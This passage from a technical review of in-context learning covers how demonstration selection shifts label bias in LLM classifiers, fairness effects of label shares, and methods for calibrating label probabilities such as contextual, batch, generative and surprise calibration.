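When a system retrieves examples by similarity, the label mix varies from query to query. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* compared this approach with using a fixed mix. The researchers gave four open models three examples per article, in datasets where between 2% and 35% of articles were relevant to a medical review. With unrestricted retrieval by similarity, the average area under the precision–recall curve was 0.470. When they required two irrelevant examples and one relevant one, it fell to 0.384, not far above the 0.357 from random selection. The score fell in all 15 datasets.

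A shifted prior alone cannot explain this loss, because it would leave the ranking of the articles unchanged. The fixed mix replaced some close examples with more distant ones and removed the clue that the neighbours' labels gave about an article's own label. But part of the loss could come from the order of the examples, because the fixed mix always put irrelevant examples first, while free retrieval put the most similar example first.

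Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Select*, go further and choose examples whose likely labels resemble those of the query. They first fine-tune RoBERTa, a small language model, as a classifier on the labelled training data. For each query, they retrieve the 30 most similar training examples and have RoBERTa predict label probabilities for the query and each candidate. The eight candidates with the highest scores enter the prompt:

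score = 0.5 × text similarity + 0.5 × (1 − JSD)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical label distributions and 1 for completely different ones.

This rule often produces an unbalanced prompt. Suppose RoBERTa gives a review a 95% probability of being positive. A candidate with the same probability and a text similarity of 0.80 scores 0.90. A candidate with a 5% probability of being positive has a JSD of 0.71, so it scores at most 0.64 even if its text similarity is 1. If at least eight candidates resemble the first one, the prompt will contain no clearly negative examples.

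With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method reached an average accuracy of 83.96% over seven datasets, compared with 81.55% for similarity alone and 76.33% for random examples. But if RoBERTa's prediction determines most of the labels in the prompt, Qwen could just repeat that prediction because of majority label bias. Comparing Qwen with RoBERTa on the four datasets that have separate RoBERTa results partly tests this.

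| Dataset | Qwen, similarity only | RoBERTa alone | Qwen, similarity and label matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subj (subjective or objective sentences) | 92.45% | 96.88% | 95.15% |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five grades) | 50.23% | 55.09% | 54.30% |
| CR (customer reviews) | 93.62% | 92.35% | 94.68% |
| SST-2 (film reviews, two classes) | 96.05% | 91.76% | 96.49% |

On Subj and SST-5, where RoBERTa was better, label matching closed 61% and 84% of the gap between the two models. Qwen would improve in this way if label matching passed on RoBERTa's answers. On CR and SST-2, Qwen was already better than RoBERTa and did not get worse, so it cannot have copied every answer. But it classified only about four more reviews correctly on CR and eight more sentences on SST-2. The SST-2 baseline is also uncertain, because another test in the same paper gives 94.07% for similarity alone.

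Qwen may rely on the labels in the prompt mainly when a text is ambiguous and otherwise classify the text on its own. If so, part of the benefit would come from combining Qwen's predictions with RoBERTa's rather than from better examples. Jiang and colleagues could test this by counting how often Qwen repeats RoBERTa's mistakes under each selection method, or by comparing their method with a simple average of the two models' probabilities.

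The method also needs enough labelled data to train a classifier. The training sets had between about 3,400 and 390,000 examples, and a developer with that much data might not need the larger model. On these four datasets, RoBERTa alone averaged 84.02%, while Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3-mini averaged 79.33% and 79.76% with examples that RoBERTa helped choose.

The results on balancing are compatible because they come from different selection methods. When examples are chosen at random, their labels carry no information about the query, so balancing the classes does little harm and ensures that every class appears. When examples are retrieved, a fixed mix discards texts close to the query and the evidence in their labels, as stratified sampling did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. If the pool is heavily skewed, a mild preference for rare classes can still help, as tuned weights did in the same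 experiments.

### Label shares in fairness tests

A developer may also want a model to treat social groups equally. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, tested whether the choice of examples helps. They gave GPT-4o-mini 16 examples and asked it to predict income (Adult), reoffending (Compas) or payment default (Credit). The favourable labels were high income, no reoffending and no default.

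In two of the conditions, every example came from the disadvantaged group, with the favourable label on half of the examples in one condition and on all of them in the other. Comparing these two isolates the effect of the label share better than comparisons involving the other conditions, which also change the mix of groups. The gap in the table is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions, in percentage points.

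| Task | Accuracy, half → all favourable | Gap, half → all favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | 77.1% → 79.7% | 15.2 → 12.8 |
| Adult, by race | 78.5% → 81.4% | 10.8 → 7.6 |
| Compas, by sex | 59.6% → 63.4% | 7.0 → 18.3 |
| Compas, by race | 61.2% → 61.5% | 50.5 → 55.3 |
| Credit, by sex | 62.8% → 71.3% | 2.5 → 8.0 |
| Credit, by age | 67.5% → 67.6% | 10.4 → 10.4 |

Accuracy did not fall in any task when all 16 examples had the same label, unlike in Liu's experiments with smaller models. The Adult results are especially hard to explain as a simple shift of the prior. Only about a quarter of the people in that dataset have high incomes, so a stronger tendency to predict high income should have lowered accuracy. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the conditions used different examples, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

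The effect on fairness was inconsistent, with smaller gaps on Adult and larger ones on Compas. Compared with random examples, balancing both groups and labels reduced the gap in two of the six tasks and increased it in the other four.

Li and colleagues also tested models on two kinds of samples from the Adult dataset: some had equal numbers from each group and class, and others kept the natural proportions. Averaged over eight ways of choosing examples, the gap between the sexes was 6.5 points on the balanced samples and 15.0 on the natural ones. They conclude that balanced test sets make language models look fairer than they are.

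Part of this difference arises because more men than women have high incomes in the natural data, so even a perfect classifier would show a gap there, though it would show none on the balanced samples. Comparing error rates among people with the same true label avoids this problem. Measured this way, the difference between the sexes was almost the same on both kinds of sample, at 7.0 and 7.1 points. The difference by race grew from 6.1 to 10.7 points, but this estimate is less precise because the natural samples of 512 people include few high earners from the smaller racial group.

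## Correcting the model's output

A developer can also leave the prompt alone and adjust the model's label probabilities afterwards. Researchers usually call this calibration. This section also uses the word in a second sense, in which a model is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right.

Nearly all the corrections have the same form:

corrected P(y | x) ∝ P(y | prompt, x) × q(y) / p̂(y)

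p̂(y) is the in-context label prior, q(y) is the share of class y in the test distribution, and ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one. The formula is the correction Saerens and colleagues derived for ordinary classifiers, with the in-context prior replacing the class shares in the training data. For the review in the worked example, it corrects the model's 57% to 25%. Replacing an assumed prior of 80% positive with 50% is equivalent to requiring an uncorrected probability of 80%, instead of 50%, before answering "positive".

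Most papers assume that the test classes are equally common, so q(y) drops out and they only have to estimate p̂(y). Five methods estimate p̂(y) in different ways.

| Method | Source of the estimate | Extra work for a fixed prompt | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Blank inputs such as "N/A" | 3 model runs | None |
| Domain-context calibration | Random words from the task's texts | 20 model runs | About 50 unlabelled texts |
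| Batch calibration | The inputs to be classified | None | About 10 unlabelled texts |
| Generative calibration | Inputs that the model writes | Writing and classifying 100 texts | None |
| Surprise calibration | How unexpected each demonstration's label was | Training a small network | Labelled examples |

### Blank inputs and random words

Zhao and colleagues introduced contextual calibration in 2021. In a task with two labels, an input with no content should make both equally likely, so any departure from 50% measures the bias. After the demonstrations "Subpar acting" and "Beautiful film", GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. To correct for this, the method divides a review's positive probability by 0.618 and its negative probability by 0.382, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A review that scored 60% positive now scores 48%, which changes its label to negative.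 In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged the estimates from "N/A", a mask token and an empty string.

The correction raised the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 from 26% to 62% on a 14-class topic task with one demonstration. With eight demonstrations from SST-2, accuracy rose from 54% to 82%. The 175-billion-parameter version already scored 95.6% on the same SST-2 prompts, so it had little room to improve.

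The choice of blank input affects the result. With one SST-2 demonstration, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the blank input and 79.4% with "the man". *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) found that "N/A" is not neutral either. Correcting GPT-J with it left its predictions on three sentiment datasets skewed towards "positive".

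"Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning" also describes a bias that comes from a task's subject matter and so can't be detected with blank inputs. On a dataset of tweets in which about half are hateful, GPT-J had no preference between "neutral" and "hate" when the input was random English words. When the input was random words from the tweets themselves, it gave "hate" a probability of 95%. Domain-context calibration therefore builds inputs of average length from random words in the task's unlabelled texts, and averages the model's predictions over 20 of these inputs.

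On 24 datasets with eight demonstrations, this correction raised average macro-F1 by 20% for GPT-J and, on a subset of them, by 18% for GPT-3. On three tweet datasets with a strong bias of this kind, GPT-J's macro-F1 rose from 50.8 to 64.2, while contextual calibration lowered it to 48.4. Adding demonstrations did not remove the bias. Uncorrected GPT-J scored 56.0 with no demonstrations and 53.7 with sixteen. Fei and colleagues also avoided the bias by replacing the label words with "X" and "Y", but the original words gave better results after correction.

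Both methods have trouble with tasks that compare two texts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan et al., 2023) gives the example of QNLI, in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. If the question and the sentence are both "N/A", the model tends to say that the sentence answers the question because the two match. The estimate then mixes the model's bias with a reasonable judgement about identical texts. Random words can also create accidental relations between the two texts.

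Contextual calibration mostly did poorly in later tests. *Beyond Performance* found little or no improvement across its 279 tasks, and the correction made label bias substantially worse in instruction-tuned models. Domain-context calibration helped when the prompt had few or no demonstrations, but it mostly failed to improve instruction-tuned models given eight or more.

The most recent test, in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), used prompts without demonstrations. Correcting with blank inputs lowered every untrained model's macro-F1 by 7.6 to 27.0 points on financial sentiment and hate speech. On three other datasets, the change was at most 2.7 points, with one exception. These results show how much a poor estimate can lower macro-F1, but not how well the method removes majority label bias, since there were no demonstrations to cause any.

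*Beyond Performance* proposes estimating the bias from the model's predictions on the demonstrations themselves. The model predicts the label of each one from a prompt that leaves it out. The demonstrations are real inputs with known labels, and the method needs no extra data. Of the corrections compared in Llama-2 models, this one performed best, and it left the least bias with eight or sixteen demonstrations. If a prompt had seven positive reviews and one negative, however, the estimate for the negative class would depend on a single review, which the model would have to classify after seeing only positive ones.

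### Averages over real inputs

Batch calibration estimates the prior by averaging the model's scores over the texts being classified anyway, so it needs no further model runs. The developer can compute this average after the model has scored all the texts or keep a running average. In tests on PaLM 2-S, a smaller version of a 2023 Google model, about ten unlabelled texts were enough for good performance.

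Zhou and colleagues ran the three methods on 13 tasks, using one demonstration per class and five different sets of demonstrations. The table gives accuracy for PaLM 2-S and the larger PaLM 2-L.

| Correction | PaLM 2-S, all tasks | PaLM 2-L, all tasks | PaLM 2-S, QNLI | PaLM 2-L, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 75.2% | 81.2% | 64.7% |
| Contextual | 62.4% | 77.8% | 56.9% | 69.7% |
| Domain-context | 65.0% | 76.9% | 65.6% | 69.0% |
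| Batch | 74.4% | 81.1% | 82.5% | 87.9% |

Each prompt had one demonstration per class, so no label was in the majority, and these gains come from removing the model's built-in preferences and the effects of the demonstrations' order and content. The same correction would apply to a skewed prompt, but this experiment didn't include one.

Batch calibration also lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy by about 3 points on two paraphrase datasets, MRPC and QQP. In both, nearly two thirds of the pairs belong to one class, so the method's assumption that classes are equally frequent may have caused the loss.

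How the predictions are averaged also affects the correction. Zhou and colleagues treat dividing by an average probability as equivalent to subtracting an average log-probability, but the logarithm of an average usually differs from the average of the logarithms. The bell-curve classifier from the earlier examples assumes that 80% of reviews are positive. On balanced test data, its average predicted probability of "positive" is only 65%, because the text of the negative reviews lowers it. Dividing its probabilities of "positive" and "negative" by 65% and 35% therefore removes less than half of the bias, while subtracting the average log-odds removes all of it.

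Another solution is to repeat the division until the average prediction matches the class shares assumed for the test data, as Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023) do in *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*. They show that this gives the same result as a logistic regression that can add a constant to each label's log-probability but cannot rescale it. In their tests on GPT-2 XL, a few dozen unlabelled texts were enough, and dividing once worked about as well as repeating the division.

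### Inputs the model writes itself

*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* identifies a shifted prior as the main error, as discussed under Bayes' rule, so it estimates the prior by averaging the model's predictions over texts the model writes. This average equals the model's prior exactly if its predictions and its writing follow one consistent probability distribution. For the classifier above, the average would be 80%, compared with 65% over real balanced reviews.

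That consistency is a strong assumption, because after four positive demonstrations a model may write almost nothing but praise yet judge real complaints in a less one-sided way. Dividing by the resulting 96% would then overcorrect. A fixed prompt needs only one set of 100 texts, but a system that retrieves new demonstrations for every query would have to generate a new set each time.

The researchers tested the method in 2023 on 12 datasets and 12 models with 774 million to 33 billion parameters. It raised average macro-F1 by up to 27 points, with the largest gain in the smallest model, GPT2-Large. With four demonstrations, corrected GPT2-XL averaged 0.64, compared with 0.57 for uncorrected OPT-30B, a model twenty times larger.

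On a news dataset, the correction reduced the standard deviation of GPT2-XL's score across different sets of demonstrations from 0.25 to 0.03, while contextual calibration reduced it only to 0.10. On the SST-2 prompts with different mixes and orders of four demonstrations, the correction improved the score for every mix, by up to 54 points. At least for GPT2-XL on an easy task with equally common classes in the test set, it could recover most of the score lost to a one-sided prompt.

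### Prompts that change with each query

When a system retrieves demonstrations for each query, the in-context prior changes every time. Contextual calibration then needs three extra inputs per query, and a separate batch estimate needs a whole batch per query. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) avoids these extra inputs by using information the model has already computed.

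For each demonstration, the method records the log probability that the language model gave each label just before the demonstration's label appeared, with a sign that marks which label was correct. A gated recurrent unit, a small neural network for sequences, takes these values for all the demonstrations as input and outputs one adjustment per label. The developer trains this network on labelled queries so that the adjusted predictions match the true labels. After training, each query needs only the usual single run of the language model.

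The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models on eight datasets, retrieving three demonstrations per query by word overlap.

| Correction | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 77.4% |
| Contextual, separate for each query | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| Batch, one estimate for all queries | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Batch, separate for each query | 76.0% | 78.8% |
| Fixed correction fitted to labelled data | 76.8% | 79.6% |
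| Surprise calibration | 78.7% | 81.0% |

The fixed correction had as many labelled examples as surprise calibration, so it is the fairest comparison. Surprise calibration outperformed it by 1.9 points for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger. Compared with no correction, surprise calibration improved Qwen2.5-7B by 14 points on MNLI but by less than one point on four of the eight datasets.

A separate batch estimate for each query did no better on average than a single estimate for all queries. On a dataset of YouTube spam, the per-query estimates lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 86.5% to 77.0%, while the single estimate barely changed it. A likely reason is that removing the bias towards the retrieved labels also removes the evidence those labels give about the query.

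Surprise calibration can avoid this mistake because it learns from labelled queries how much weight to give the retrieved labels. Its output may therefore include evidence about the query as well as a correction for bias. The researchers argue that the network has learned the prior, because its corrected probability ratios correlate closely with those from batch calibration (R² of 0.84 on MRPC and 0.98 on RTE). But both methods start from the same uncorrected probabilities, so their results would correlate strongly even if their corrections differed.

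The method is limited because it needs labels. Training on them also ties the correction to the class frequencies of the training queries, so if those frequencies change after deployment, the network will keep correcting for the old ones.

### When the test classes are not equally common

Suppose that 80% of the developer's reviews are positive, and the prompt has led the model to assume 80%. The review with a 57% probability of being positive then has the right probability and label. A correction that assumes equal classes would lower the probability to 25% and change the label to negative, although most such reviews are positive. With q set to 80/20, the formula would multiply and divide by the same numbers, leaving the prediction unchanged.

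Batch calibration can do even more harm here, because the model's average prediction over real inputs partly reflects their true class frequencies. Even a perfect classifier would label 80% of these reviews positive, and the method would correct for this as if it were bias. The table shows the accuracy of the bell-curve classifier, which assumes an 80/20 prior, on two test sets.

| Correction | Half of test reviews positive | 80% of test reviews positive |
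|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 89% |
| Divide once by the average probability | 82% | 84% |
| Subtract the average log-odds | 84% | 71% |

The last method, subtracting the average log-odds, is the best on balanced data and the worst on skewed data, where it makes the classifier behave as if only 23% of reviews were positive. Jhawar and Wang analysed this recentring error. If a developer cares about balanced accuracy, dividing by the prior is still right on the skewed data, because the goal is then to weight the classes equally. Subtracting the average log-odds overcorrects even for that goal.

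The simplest remedy is to set q from knowledge of the task, as in one version of Estienne and colleagues' method. One of their datasets sorts questions into six types, of which the most common makes up 28% and the rarest 2%. Assuming equal shares would multiply the odds of the rarest type against the most common one by 14. In their experiments, they took the shares from training labels, but they suggest that a developer could often estimate them without labels.

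A small labelled sample can also be used to choose how much correction to apply. Zhou and colleagues multiply the estimated bias by a strength γ and choose the value that gives the best accuracy on labelled data. Setting γ to 0 applies no correction, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary batch calibration. With two classes, changing γ moves the decision threshold, so tuning it on labelled data can compensate for a wrong assumption about the class proportions in the test data. With more classes, a single γ cannot correct every pair of labels separately.

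For PaLM 2-S, tuning γ raised average accuracy only from 74.3% to 75.3%, but accuracy on MRPC, one of the imbalanced datasets, rose from 68.6% to 74.3%. Accuracy fell by more than one percentage point on four of the 13 tasks, which can happen when the best γ for the labelled sample is not the best for the test data.

### Estimating the test shares without labels

If the test shares are unknown, a developer can try to infer them from unlabelled inputs. Saerens and colleagues proposed expectation-maximisation for this purpose, a procedure that alternates between two steps:

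1. Correct every prediction with the current estimate q_t: P_t(y | x_i) ∝ P(y | prompt, x_i) × q_t(y) / p̂(y)
2. Average the corrected predictions to get a new estimate: q_{t+1}(y) = (1/n) Σ P_t(y | x_i)

The estimate starts at p̂, and the steps repeat until the estimate stops changing. On balanced reviews, the bell-curve classifier with a prior of 80% would give successive estimates of 80%, 65%, 57% and 53%, approaching the true 50%.

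This works because a correct model's predictions still carry information about the class shares, despite the influence of its prior. The procedure requires the right p̂ and the right distribution of texts within each class. If the model gives too much or too little weight to the evidence in a text, the procedure will estimate the wrong shares.

*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* tested the procedure on prompted models, along with another estimator from Lipton and colleagues. The estimates were plausible in a few runs but extremely unstable overall, and performance often fell well below that of the uncorrected model. The problem was worst on datasets with many labels. The paper therefore kept the assumption that classes are equally frequent, while acknowledging that this is often false in practice.

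*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* reported more success with models that return probabilities over a list of options. It mainly tested Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026, which classified texts without demonstrations. The researchers resampled the test sets to 50 different class mixes and measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

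Expectation-maximisation lowered this error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment (95% interval 1.6 to 3.7) and by 1.8 on hate speech (0.8 to 2.7). Jev was worst calibrated on these two datasets. The effect on the other three was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Correction worked much better with labelled data. On hate speech, over a larger set of simulated shifts, the average error was 0.271 without correction and 0.254 with expectation-maximisation alone. It fell to 0.071 with a method that uses labels to fit a single multiplier for all log-probabilities and a separate constant for each class before applying expectation-maximisation. Most of this method's benefit came from correcting errors that Jev made even when the class shares had not changed.

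The generative calibration study used the procedure to infer the true class shares, starting from a prior estimated on text the model had written. For Jev, the researchers took p̂ from the model's average prediction on hundreds or thousands of real texts, so the procedure had to detect only changes from that baseline.

The bell-curve classifier, for example, has an average prediction of 65% on balanced real reviews. If p̂ is 65% and the new reviews are also balanced, the first estimate of q is 65%, and the procedure stops without changing anything. It can't do much harm in this case, but it also leaves the original bias in place. The result for Jev was similar. It gave the neutral class an average share of 41% on financial texts, although 59.5% were neutral, and expectation-maximisation hardly changed its calibration error when the class shares stayed the same.

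Using the true share, 59.5%, as the neutral share in p̂ made calibration under shift worse, because the procedure then treated Jev's bias as a change in the data. Calibration error was 0.172, compared with 0.107 without correction and 0.089 with Jev's own average as the neutral share.

Other differences probably contributed. The older study used models from 2023 or earlier, with a few demonstrations that changed from run to run, and estimated p̂ from 100 generated texts, or about seven per label on a task with 14 labels. It also measured macro-F1, while the Jev study measured calibration error, so the gains for Jev do not mean that it chose more correct labels. The resampling guaranteed pure label shift, and the correction could do worse on real data, where the texts within each class also change.

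### What rescaling cannot repair

A correction based on a fixed prior moves the decision threshold but does not change how the model ranks the inputs. If the model scores complaints as more positive than praise, no choice of p̂ or q will correct the ranking. This is why correcting the prior improved Qwen2's result on five-grade film reviews by only one point, and why nine of the 45 collapsed cases in Guo and Yuan's experiments did not recover. Correction also did not fix some of the failures that Liu found when every demonstration had the same label.

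Fixing the ranking requires a method, such as further training, that can change how strongly the model weighs each text. In *Beyond Performance*, training a small add-on to the model's weights on 16 labelled examples raised performance far more than contextual or domain-context calibration did. It also made accuracy more even across classes, although large differences remained and the average predicted probabilities became more skewed.

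Multiplying by a ratio also cannot correct a probability of zero, because the result is still zero. Language models rarely produce an exact zero, but the service that delivers their answers may round small probabilities to zero. Jev's interface returns probabilities to two decimal places, and the correct label had a probability of zero for between 0.4% and 7% of test texts, depending on the dataset.

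Such losses can matter even when the original probability was tiny. Suppose a model gives the rarer label a probability of 0.4% on some text, and its average for that label is 0.2%. If the two classes are equally common, the correction raises the label's probability to 67% and makes it the answer. But if the original probability is first rounded to two decimals, it becomes zero, and the correction can't raise it. Dividing by rounded or very small estimates of p̂ can instead make a label's weight far too large. When the researchers corrected Jev with blank inputs, the resulting weights differed by up to six orders of magnitude, enough for a single label to dominate almost regardless of the text.
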